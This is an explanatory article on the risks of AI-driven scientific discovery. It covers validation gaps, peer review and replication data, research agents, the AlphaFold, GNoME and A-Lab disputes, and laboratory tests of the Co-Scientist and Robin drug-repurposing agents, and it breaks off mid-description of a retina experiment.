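# Risks in AI-driven scientific discovery: validation gaps, overreliance and the move to general research agents

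## How scientific results are checked, and what research agents change

AI-driven scientific discovery uses artificial intelligence to do parts of research, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data, proving theorems and writing papers. The idea is decades old. In the 2000s, a "robot scientist" called Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, but its engineers had chosen the organism, the tests and the kinds of question in advance. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are much less restricted. The same product can propose a drug target and analyse crime statistics. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, while only 27% believed they had adequate training.

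The value of new claims to science depends on whether anyone finds out which are true. Validation means testing whether a claim is true through experiment, proof, or independent data and analysis. The validation gap is the difference between the number of claims that people and machines produce and the number that someone has adequately tested. This gap existed long before language models because science's usual checks are slow and incomplete.

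### The checks on an ordinary result

Suppose a psychologist finds that people who slept less than six hours remember fewer words from a list than people who slept eight.

The researcher's first check is her own controls. She gives everyone the test at the same hour, and an assistant scores the answers without knowing who slept how long. These controls rule out the rival explanations she thought of, but not the ones she missed. For example, the short sleepers could have more stressful jobs. The controls also don't catch mistakes in the code that sorts people into groups.

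A researcher's co-authors can ask awkward questions, such as why eleven participants are missing from the final analysis. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, strongly emphasizes this kind of questioning. A human researcher has a reputation to lose and can face sanctions for misconduct, which gives her co-authors some reason to trust her answers. But they also share her data, many of her assumptions and her interest in publishing.

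Journals send manuscripts to a few outside experts for peer review. These reviewers can spot a missing control group or a conclusion that the data don't support. They normally see the text but not the raw data, so they can miss a coding error or an invented data set. Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the text. In a trial described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers with nine major errors planted in each. On average the reviewers caught between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing.

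Computational reproduction means getting the published result again from the same data and code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" this way. It catches programming slips and misreported numbers, but not bad data. If the psychologist's volunteers misremembered how long they slept, the rerun will give the same wrong answer. Often nobody can attempt a reproduction because the data are unavailable. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested claims from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. Data were available for 24% of 600 papers. The teams tried to reproduce 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately with 74% of them, and precisely with 54%. The rate of at least approximate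 success was 91% where the original authors had shared both data and code, and 38% where the teams had to rebuild the data set from public sources.

SCORE also tested robustness by having other analysts analyse the same data in their own reasonable way. At least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. So in about a quarter of the reanalyses, the conclusion depended on choices that a reader of the published paper would have had little reason to question.

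Replication, the check that exposes flukes, tests a claim again with new data or a new experiment, such as giving the same word list to other volunteers in another laboratory. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted it for 164 papers and got a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49%. Across 13 ways of judging success, the rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to one of 0.10, though some shrinkage was to be expected because the team had chosen only positive results. A replication can fail because it was badly designed, because chance hid a real effect, or because the two studies differed in a way nobody thought important, so the 49% figure does not mean that half of the papers are false. A replication can also succeed only because it copies a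 flaw in the original design.

The last check is use. If a sleep clinic builds a treatment on the finding and patients' memories do not improve, something is wrong, and this can show up in conditions that the first study never touched. It may take years, and a paper that nobody builds on never gets it. Tim Errington, one of the leaders of SCORE, remarked that "in some ways, the hard work begins after making a discovery". (The SCORE papers are old enough that things may have improved since: many journals now require authors to share data and code.)

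### What a research agent is

A research agent is a large language model that has a research goal and tools, and plans and carries out the steps itself. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classify systems by who chooses the next action. They do not count a system as a research agent if a person chooses every step.

The model reads text and produces text, including plans and commands. The tools might be a literature search, a programming environment, a database or a laboratory robot. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, connects the model to the tools. The model writes a command, such as a search for papers on sleep and memory. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model reads them and writes the next command, perhaps a statistical analysis of a public data set. The loop continues until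 the model reports that it has finished or a person stops it. For larger jobs, the agent starts subagents, which are further runs of a model with a narrower task, such as criticising a hypothesis that another subagent proposed. Scientists can also write "skills", usually plain text files with instructions for doing a task their own laboratory's way, as Google DeepMind explains in *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

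Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, show how little human input research agents now need. The two Purdue University researchers gave commercially available agents a field or topic, a collection of papers, some software and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. They required a fresh agent with no memory of the work to review each result. On one computer, with subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers within a few weeks, mostly in optimisation theory, including 22 complete drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but it is not yet known how much of the rest is correct, new or useful.

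An AI scientist system, such as Autoscience Institute's Carl, is a research agent meant to run the whole workflow, from idea to written paper. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of the four papers Carl had written with varying amounts of human help, without knowing that the author was a machine.

Developers train a specialised model for one scientific task with a defined output. AlphaFold, for example, takes a protein's sequence and returns a three-dimensional structure, with a confidence score for each part. Because the output always has the same form, scientists can compare many predictions with measured structures and work out how often, and where, the model is wrong. An agent, by contrast, takes a request in plain language and may return a ranked list of hypotheses, a data analysis or a proof.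 No single error rate covers all of these, and the error rate for one is a poor guide to the others. Google DeepMind acknowledges that nobody has yet found a way to give agents reliable confidence scores for open-ended reasoning. Reliability is even harder to judge when an agent uses a specialised model as a tool, because a prediction with a well-measured error rate can then become part of an argument whose error rate nobody has measured.

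Agents also weaken the check that co-authors provide. Mo points out that people can question an agent, but its answer may not reflect how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences for a wrong answer.

### Why ideas may outrun tests

In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind concedes that agents can produce hypotheses and analyses at low cost while experiments and expert attention remain slow and expensive, so the share of untested claims will grow unless checking also becomes less expensive. This central worry is more interesting than the essay's enthusiasm about the agents' output, which deserves a discount because the company sells research agents and uses the same essay to urge governments to secure scientists' access to them.

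A laboratory that has 20 ideas a year and can run 10 experiments tests half of its ideas. If an AI agent raises the number of ideas to 200 and the laboratory can still run only 10 experiments, it tests 5% of them.

The claim about easily generated ideas assumes that the ideas are good enough to need testing. If an expert could dismiss most of them at a glance, a longer list would add little work. Gusev and Bernal Neira think their agents' drafts need much closer review than that, and Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Google DeepMind's agent Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. Finding that claim may take a specialist. However, most scientists already had more ideas than they could test, as Google DeepMind itself says, and struggled to choose among them. An agent that ranks ideas well could make each experiment more productive even as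 the share of untested ideas grows. An untested hypothesis can cause harm only if someone publishes it as a finding or acts on it.

The claim about slow tests assumes that the capacity to check results stays roughly constant. On the same assumption, Mo projects that the validation gap would grow by a factor of between 2⁸ and 2¹⁵ in five years (roughly 250 to 30,000), because the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This is a weak forecast, because an agent that can work for twice as long does not necessarily make twice as many claims, and nobody has measured whether checking capacity is constant. Still, the assumption is roughly right for much of science, since biologists, for example, have to wait for cells to grow. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories, but describes them as expensive, at an early stage and suitable only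 for some fields.

Mathematics is the standard exception, because an agent can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer can then check each step with almost no effort. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a case from the theory of gases in which Lean accepted a statement that was true only because zero was the only object it applied to.

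AI could make checking easier in other fields, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) gives reasons to expect that it will also add to the work. Better models help with checking, but they also produce more interconnected material to check, sometimes in fields the researcher does not know well. Evidence from working scientists fits this. In *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), people in drug development described AI tools that sped up their searches but also gave them fabricated publications and wrong citations, so effort moved from finding papers to verifying them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among the scientists who save time with AI tools, 46% spend over a quarter of that time verifying the tools' output. About half spend a quarter or less, so for many of them checking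 uses up only part of the time saved.

AI systems can do some of the reviewing. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. These figures compare well with those of the *BMJ* reviewers, but the papers and errors were different, and Litvak did not count false alarms. Performance also varies widely between tools. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught more than 80% of one broad class of planted errors, while two reviewers built specially for machine-learning papers caught under 3% of errors overall. Automated methods have been less successful at predicting which claims will replicate. In SCORE, none of the three tested did so consistently, while groups of people got 76% to 78% right.

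Mo objects to using AI to check AI results because each check needs checking too, and this ends only with human judgment. That seems too strong, since people can recheck a random sample of a tool's verdicts, estimate how often it errs, and decide how far to rely on it. A more serious limit is that a reviewer of text, human or machine, does not run the experiment. Checking may well become cheap for claims that someone can settle from a paper, its data and its code, but stay expensive for claims about what happens in a cell or a patient.

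### Untested claims, ready trust and shared errors

AI in science raises three problems that have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Discussions often treat them as a single problem.

Claims go untested because there are more results than people, instruments and time to check them, so even perfectly sceptical scientists would face a backlog. Laboratory funding helps, and so does better record-keeping, because reviewers who have time to check a result still need records to inspect. Ding and colleagues looked at 24 automated research systems, most of them in computing, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

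Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Overreliance is using a system's output with less checking than its error rate warrants, so light checking of a very accurate tool is not overreliance. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) surveyed climate scientists who had written a report with an AI assistant. Of those who responded, 69% trusted it partially, 31% did not trust it at all and nobody trusted it fully. When asked whether it had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The percentages are consistent with a group of only thirteen people. Surveys are also a poor way to measure automation bias, because people cannot report errors they did not notice. Measuring it takes an experiment in which the researchers know where the errors are.

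Correlated errors are mistakes that several users or checkers share because they depend on the same model or data. When errors are correlated, even many checks by careful people may provide little assurance about a claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for averaging equally correlated judgments, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. With nine judges and ρ at 0.44 this comes to two, and no number of extra judges would bring it above 2.3. Lowering the correlation helps much more than adding judges. When Litvak pooled the errors caught by all the systems in his test, which came from several developers, the total rose from 71 to 93. Gusev and Bernal Neira used one company's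 model to check work from another's for the same reason.

Independent checks matter most when the right answer is unknown, as it usually is in research. The research institute Data & Society (2025) connects this to the experimenter's regress, a term coined by the sociologist Harry Collins. Scientists need to know the correct result to tell whether an experiment was done properly, but they need a properly done experiment to know the correct result. If a model flags signs of disease that no doctor sees, neither the doctors' disagreement nor a second run of the same model can show whether the model is right. The doctors need a biopsy or other evidence that does not depend on the model.

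## Specialised models and their tests: AlphaFold, GNoME and A-Lab

Since 1994, biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have been able to check their predictions against independent evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape can take a laboratory months or years, so researchers have long wanted to compute it from the amino acid sequence. Laboratories keep measuring new structures anyway, and researchers can test predictions against these new measurements.

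CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a competition held every two years to test predictions of protein structure. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Because the structures are unpublished, teams can't look them up or train models on them. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions once the assessors have superimposed the two structures. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) In 2020 the second version of DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable to experiment.

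That figure describes a typical protein in the test, but a biologist usually cares about one particular protein. AlphaFold therefore gives every amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well that part of the prediction would agree with a measurement. DeepMind trained the model to make this estimate by comparing its predictions with known structures. Vivek Natarajan of Google DeepMind thinks scientists value AlphaFold partly for these scores, because they show when to use another method.

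### How a biologist reads the score

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug could sit in the cleft between the two halves of a protein. AlphaFold predicts a structure in which nearly every amino acid in both halves has a confidence score above 90, while the short stretch connecting them scores 40. As a rule of thumb, she can trust even fine detail above 90. Between 70 and 90 the course of the chain is probably right, and between 50 and 70 she should be careful. Below 50 she should ignore the predicted shape, though a very low score can still be informative because it often marks a stretch that has no fixed shape in the cell.

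The cleft may be unreliable even though both of its walls score above 90. pLDDT measures confidence in the local structure around each amino acid, and AlphaFold can get both halves right while their positions relative to each other are little better than a guess. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, measures confidence in those relative positions. For any two amino acids, it estimates how far out of place the second would be if the prediction and the true structure were lined up on the first. If the estimate between the two halves is 25 ångströms, the cleft may not exist.

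High scores can mislead in other ways. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and AlphaFold usually returns only one. Some proteins take a fixed shape only when they attach to a partner, and AlphaFold may give the attached shape with high confidence for the protein on its own. A mutation that makes a protein lose its shape may barely change the prediction. Biologists can use the model safely largely because they know about these limits. DeepMind has released over 200 million predicted structures, far more than anyone will measure, and the scores at least help readers decide which parts of a structure not to rely on.

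### GNoME's crystals

A narrow task does not guarantee a good test. In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that GNoME, a DeepMind model for predicting crystals, had found 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable.

GNoME estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. To decide whether the crystal is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of every combination of other compounds that contains the same atoms. The combinations with the lowest energy form the convex hull. A crystal on the hull is stable because it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds, as a crystal above the hull could. The energies come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for computing how electrons behave in a material. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, DeepMind trained GNoME on DFT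 results from existing databases, checked the most promising crystals with new DFT calculations, and added those results to the training data.

DeepMind tested GNoME against DFT calculations, whereas CASP tests AlphaFold against experiments. If DFT is wrong about a crystal, GNoME can match it perfectly and still be wrong. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts typical DFT errors in formation energy at tens of millielectronvolts per atom, about the same size as the margin by which most compounds count as stable. The standard calculations also describe a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in its assigned place, but chemists make crystals in hot furnaces, where similar elements often swap places at random. Most of the later argument was about this swapping, which chemists call disorder.

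In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for credible, new and useful compounds among GNoME's crystals and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public archive of the crystals, then drew 10 at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures. One archive entry, the fluoride TbSmF₃₀, had so much fluorine that its crystal contained whole fluorine molecules. More than 18,000 entries in the full list contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A further 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to about 11%. For each of the 10 random entries, they found a known crystal with a closely related structure, usually a more symmetrical one. They still thought the list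 must contain some strikingly new compounds and judged the underlying approach sound.

All ten sampled entries had a known relative, but a sample this small is statistically compatible with as many as a quarter of the entries, or almost 100,000 crystals, having none. The count of symmetry types is better evidence because it covers the whole list. The four most common types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. Among measured crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1%. GNoME's list would show this pattern if GNoME had assigned fixed places to atoms that in reality mix, since that lowers a crystal's symmetry.

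Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. He and his colleagues trained a model on measured crystals, and it predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered, according to Nature. This is also a model's prediction, but it comes from different data, so it is less likely to repeat GNoME's mistakes. A disordered compound may still be new. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes an automated search that found known disordered versions of only 0.73% of a large sample of GNoME's crystals. The paper attributes much of that low figure to gaps in the reference data, since a manual search found many more plausible matches.

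"We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper," DeepMind replied to a reporter for 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* The company said that it had deliberately reused known structures with different elements, and that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. By 2025 its count was more than 700. These results are good evidence that GNoME can identify compounds that exist, but they reveal little about its success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other predictions chemists have tried and failed to make.

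The two sides now agree more about what the list is for. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of GNoME who has since left DeepMind to found a company, accepts that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and describes the tool as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. They still disagree about novelty. *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, an article in *C&EN*, reports that Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database. The group also thinks that more than 10% of the stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones. The exact duplicates are a small part of the list, but they are embarrassing because a routine check should catch them. By December 2025 critics were calling for the GNoME paper to be retracted.

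### A-Lab's compounds

An obvious way to address doubts about predicted crystals is to try making them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) seemed to do this in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published alongside the GNoME paper. They reported that in 17 days A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations, and were cross-checked against DeepMind's data.

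Models trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and temperatures. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them and carried the product to an X-ray machine, where other models identified its contents. If the target made up half of the product or less, another algorithm suggested a new recipe. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked, which means much of the success came from repeated attempts.

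The problem was identifying the compounds. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and researchers adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. But an ordered compound and its disordered version can produce almost the same pattern, except for a few weak extra peaks from the ordered one. A good match with the ordered structure is therefore weak evidence for it unless researchers have also tested the disordered one.

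Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's diffraction patterns in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to the summary in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), about two thirds of the compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the targets, and chemists had already reported most of the rest. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected this. He told *Nature* that A-Lab had made the compounds it claimed, and that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

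In the journal's *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues qualified their claim of novelty, writing that the materials were new to the prediction platform but "not necessarily new to science". *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) dates the correction to January 2026. Szymanski and colleagues removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and independent reviewers assessed the work. This left 36 successes out of 57, with four more that could not be confirmed or ruled out by X-rays alone. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" rather than "novel" materials, but the corrected version on PubMed Central still has a summary line about 41 novel compounds.

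The claim that A-Lab discovered 41 new materials no longer stands, and the claim that it made most of its targets depends on whether a disordered version counts. Ceder's standard is reasonable for judging whether a robot can follow a recipe, but too loose for judging the prediction, because disorder can change the properties that made the material desirable. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group has since published a method that sends ambiguous X-ray results to a human expert.

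Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida applied the stricter standard to 34 predicted three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases. They melted the ingredients with an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three passed. Ten others came out disordered, and many samples separated into several substances. Arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so some of those that failed may form by another route. Novelty was hard to check even for researchers who were alert to the problem. The team learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that three of the compounds were already known. One of them was in the standard database of measured crystals, although the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

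Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier team that did far better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts. That team worked within one chemical family whose stability chemists understand well, and computed the competing energies itself. Another team also did its own calculations, but in a less familiar area, and failed with all 15 of its candidates. A success rate in one part of chemistry is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

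Warning scores for crystal predictions are at least partly possible. The Florida team used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's chemical formula. Nine of the ten compounds that turned out to be disordered versions of the predicted ones had an estimate above 50%, while the three new compounds had 20% or less. But several compounds with estimates close to zero still failed because they separated into other compounds.

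### Handing the task to a general agent

When a research agent takes over a job like this, scientists lose the blind test and calibrated score that made AlphaFold dependable, and they no longer have a well-defined range of problems on which the tool is known to work. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that most scientific benchmarks for AI test a single prediction, often on problems whose answers may have leaked into the training data. A high score for predicting how well a battery material conducts ions is weak evidence that an agent can choose a good candidate, get it made and interpret a surprising measurement. Feedback is also slow. A DFT calculation takes hours and provides only a proxy for stability. Making the material can take months, and then someone has to interpret the result, as the A-Lab dispute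 showed.

A general research agent can do a wider range of tasks than a specialised model. GNoME can estimate whether a crystal is stable, but an agent can also look up whether anyone has made it, what the ingredients cost and whether they are dangerous. The agent can call a specialised model when it needs one. It also leaves a record of its steps and stated reasons that a chemist can criticise, although those reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

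Pires and colleagues tried this with Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. They connected it to a database of about 15 million DFT calculations, several specialised models and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked it for a non-toxic solar-cell material, made of common elements, that nobody had tried in a cell and that a laboratory could make. The agent first picked a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur, but dropped it when the reaction table showed that the best synthesis would release too little energy to favour the ordered crystal over a disordered mixture. It then chose Sr₂ZnP₂, which chemists had made once, in 2011. A specialised model predicted a band gap, the property that determines which light a solar cell can absorb, of 1.63 electronvolts. The researchers later calculated 1.50, a difference within the model's average error of 0.17. The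 search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

With web search alone, the same agent proposed what the literature already discussed. The specialised resources clearly mattered, but they also had weaknesses. Ranking reactions by the energy they release did worse than chance at identifying the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions often involve substances that nobody handles in air. The agent could use the literature to rule out such routes. Pires and colleagues also added each tool's typical errors to the description the agent reads, since otherwise it would confidently repeat the tool's mistakes. This is a sensible way to convey some of the information in a calibrated score, but it gives no error rate for the final recommendation.

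The experiment is only a demonstration. The researchers built the tools themselves, ran each question once with each set of tools, and checked the band gap with another calculation rather than a measurement. They also compared an agent with and without specialised tools, so the experiment does not show whether the agent with tools would outperform a specialised model working alone.

In drug discovery, the argument for specialised systems often comes from people who sell them. In a 2026 interview with Raminderpal Singh, Srijit Seal, who builds toxicology agents at the company Human Chemical, said that a general language model cannot be relied on to understand a molecule or find the right toxicity tools. He may well be right, but he gave no scores to support the claim. In one case study he discussed, a company's agent finished a lung-disease project in under two hours instead of the usual two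 to three weeks, but this measures speed, not accuracy. His own company's agent combines specialised prediction models with searches of the literature and regulatory data, so it is more like the well-equipped agent in the materials experiment than like AlphaFold.

Better tools may not make up for a weak language model, either. Bisht and colleagues cite a study that attributed differences in agents' success mainly to the underlying model, whose reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, compared with 1.5% for the scaffolding. This is consistent with the materials result, because scaffolding organises an agent's work, whereas Pires and colleagues gave their agent data it could not have found on the web.

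A fair comparison would give the same unpublished problems to a general agent, the same agent with specialised tools, and the specialised model alone, then score all three against laboratory measurements. Without the specialised model's results, an impressive score may be due more to an easy problem than to the agent's ability. Google DeepMind's account of Co-Scientist lacks this comparison. It compares the agent's choice of liver drugs with one expert's choice, but not with the output of a model built to find new uses for drugs.

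## Drug hypotheses tested in the laboratory: Co-Scientist and Robin

On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two research agents that suggest new uses for existing drugs. Google DeepMind built Co-Scientist, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, built Robin. In both projects, people tested some of the suggestions on human cells in a laboratory. Most of what research agents produce gets less testing than this.

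Finding new uses for old drugs is a sensible job for a system that can read a great deal. The drug has already passed safety tests for another disease, and the clue that it might help elsewhere may have been in the literature for years. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of FutureHouse's paper, gives the example of dabrafenib. By 2010 researchers knew how this cancer drug acts, but they took another ten years, and a mass screen of compounds, to notice that the same action can protect hearing. The hypotheses are also "largely straightforward", as Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) puts it, since each proposes that a particular drug will work for a particular disease.

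Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, and Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two papers. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a system built today might choose better drugs, but the experiments would take just as long.

### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an approved drug that could treat a particular leukaemia, and can add constraints or papers. Several agents then divide the work. Some search the literature and write hypotheses. Another, which Meares (2026) describes in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* as a virtual peer reviewer, looks for errors and for earlier papers that already contain the idea. Others merge or simplify the best hypotheses and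 send them back for another round, and one collects recurring criticisms so that the next batch can avoid them.

The ranking comes from a tournament. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. A language model reads two hypotheses, sometimes after a simulated debate about them, and picks the better one, and the winner takes points from the loser. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

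1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

So a hypothesis with 1,400 points should beat one with 1,200 about 76% of the time. After the match, each hypothesis's rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much ratings change. With K at 32, a common choice in chess, the higher-rated hypothesis would gain about 8 points by winning and lose about 24 by losing.

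An Elo rating only compares a hypothesis with its rivals, so one hypothesis will rank first even if all of them are false. The rating also depends on a language model's judgments, which could favor a well-argued hypothesis that rests on an invented fact. *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, quotes Google's researchers as calling the potential for hallucinations "intrinsic" to these models.

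Google's researchers checked the ratings against hard science questions with known answers, and the higher-rated answers were right more often. That is decent evidence that the tournament beats picking at random. But a new use for a drug, unlike those questions, depends on facts that nobody has measured yet.

### Leukaemia: five drugs tested

One of the laboratory tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Co-Scientist's suggestions came to 30 candidate drugs. Cancer specialists read the proposals and picked out the most promising, and the researchers tested five drugs, of which three showed activity against the leukaemia. (AACR describes a panel of 30 experts, but 30 was the number of candidates.)

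The researchers used cancer cell lines, which keep dividing in a dish. In such tests, researchers give batches of cells rising concentrations of a drug and compare their survival with that of untreated batches. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved the viability of one cell line at about 7 nanomolar, a concentration that doctors could plausibly reach in a patient.

Three successes out of five is hard to interpret, because so small a sample is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. It would help to compare the result with five drugs that the same specialists had chosen without Co-Scientist, or with five cancer drugs drawn at random, because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. It is also unclear how much credit belongs to Co-Scientist, since specialists who were good at rejecting ineffective drugs could have got three successes in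 five from a mediocre list of 30.

A treatment is a long way off. Researchers would first want to test whether the drugs spare healthy blood-forming cells at the same dose, and whether they work on fresh cells from patients, which vary much more than a cell line does. Animal studies and clinical trials would follow. According to Nature Asia, Co-Scientist's developers agree that their candidates need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

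### Liver fibrosis: the agent against an expert

The liver study compared Co-Scientist's drug suggestions with a human expert's choices for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who has worked on the liver for decades, chose two candidate drugs from his own reading, and Co-Scientist suggested three. His laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clumps of several kinds of human liver cell, grown in small wells. The team induced scarring with TGFβ, a signalling protein that drives fibrosis in the body.

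*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) reported on 14 drugs. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs reduced fibrosis, and Google DeepMind says that neither of Peltz's two showed any benefit. The later journal version covers 25 drugs. Three drugs already known to reduce fibrosis also did so here, which shows that the organoids can register a real effect. One of Co-Scientist's drugs, the cancer treatment vorinostat, reduced by 91% the changes that TGFβ causes in how the cells' DNA is packaged. It also promoted liver cell regeneration.

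Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of the expert's two did, which is weak statistical evidence that Co-Scientist chose better. If two of the five drugs were going to work no matter who chose them, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is still 3 in 10. One expert choosing two drugs is also a small sample of human judgment. The more useful result is that the two successful drugs had a measurable effect in human tissue.

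When the early results came out in 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all the drugs were already well established as antifibrotic. If he is right, Co-Scientist retrieved a good idea from the literature rather than discovering a new one. That could still be useful, since Peltz had searched the same literature and picked something else, but it would be a lesser achievement.

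Organoids have no blood supply, and TGFβ can cause changes in days that take years in a patient. The 91% figure concerns DNA packaging, not the amount of scar in a liver. Vorinostat also has side effects that a cancer patient may accept for a few months, but someone with slowly advancing fibrosis might need to take it for years. A trial would have to find a tolerable dose and then show that scarring shrinks or stops spreading in patients who take the drug, compared with patients who don't.

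### Robin and the retina

Robin takes the name of a disease as input and works in rounds. People run the experiments between them. Ghareeb and colleagues describe a run on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in old age.

Robin first had to choose what to measure. Its literature agent, Crow, reviewed 151 papers, and Robin used Crow's reports to propose ten possible causes of macular degeneration and a laboratory test for each. A language model then compared the ten in pairs. The top-ranked one involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that support the light-sensitive cells of the eye and engulf the worn-out material they shed. The layer engulfs less of this material as people age, and less still in people with the disease, so a drug that restores this ability might help.

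After a second search, this time covering about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and drug combinations. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each, and the language model ranked them. The researchers tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them. They gave the cells a drug for an hour, added the beads for three hours and measured how much the cells lit up. The control cells received only DMSO, the solvent.

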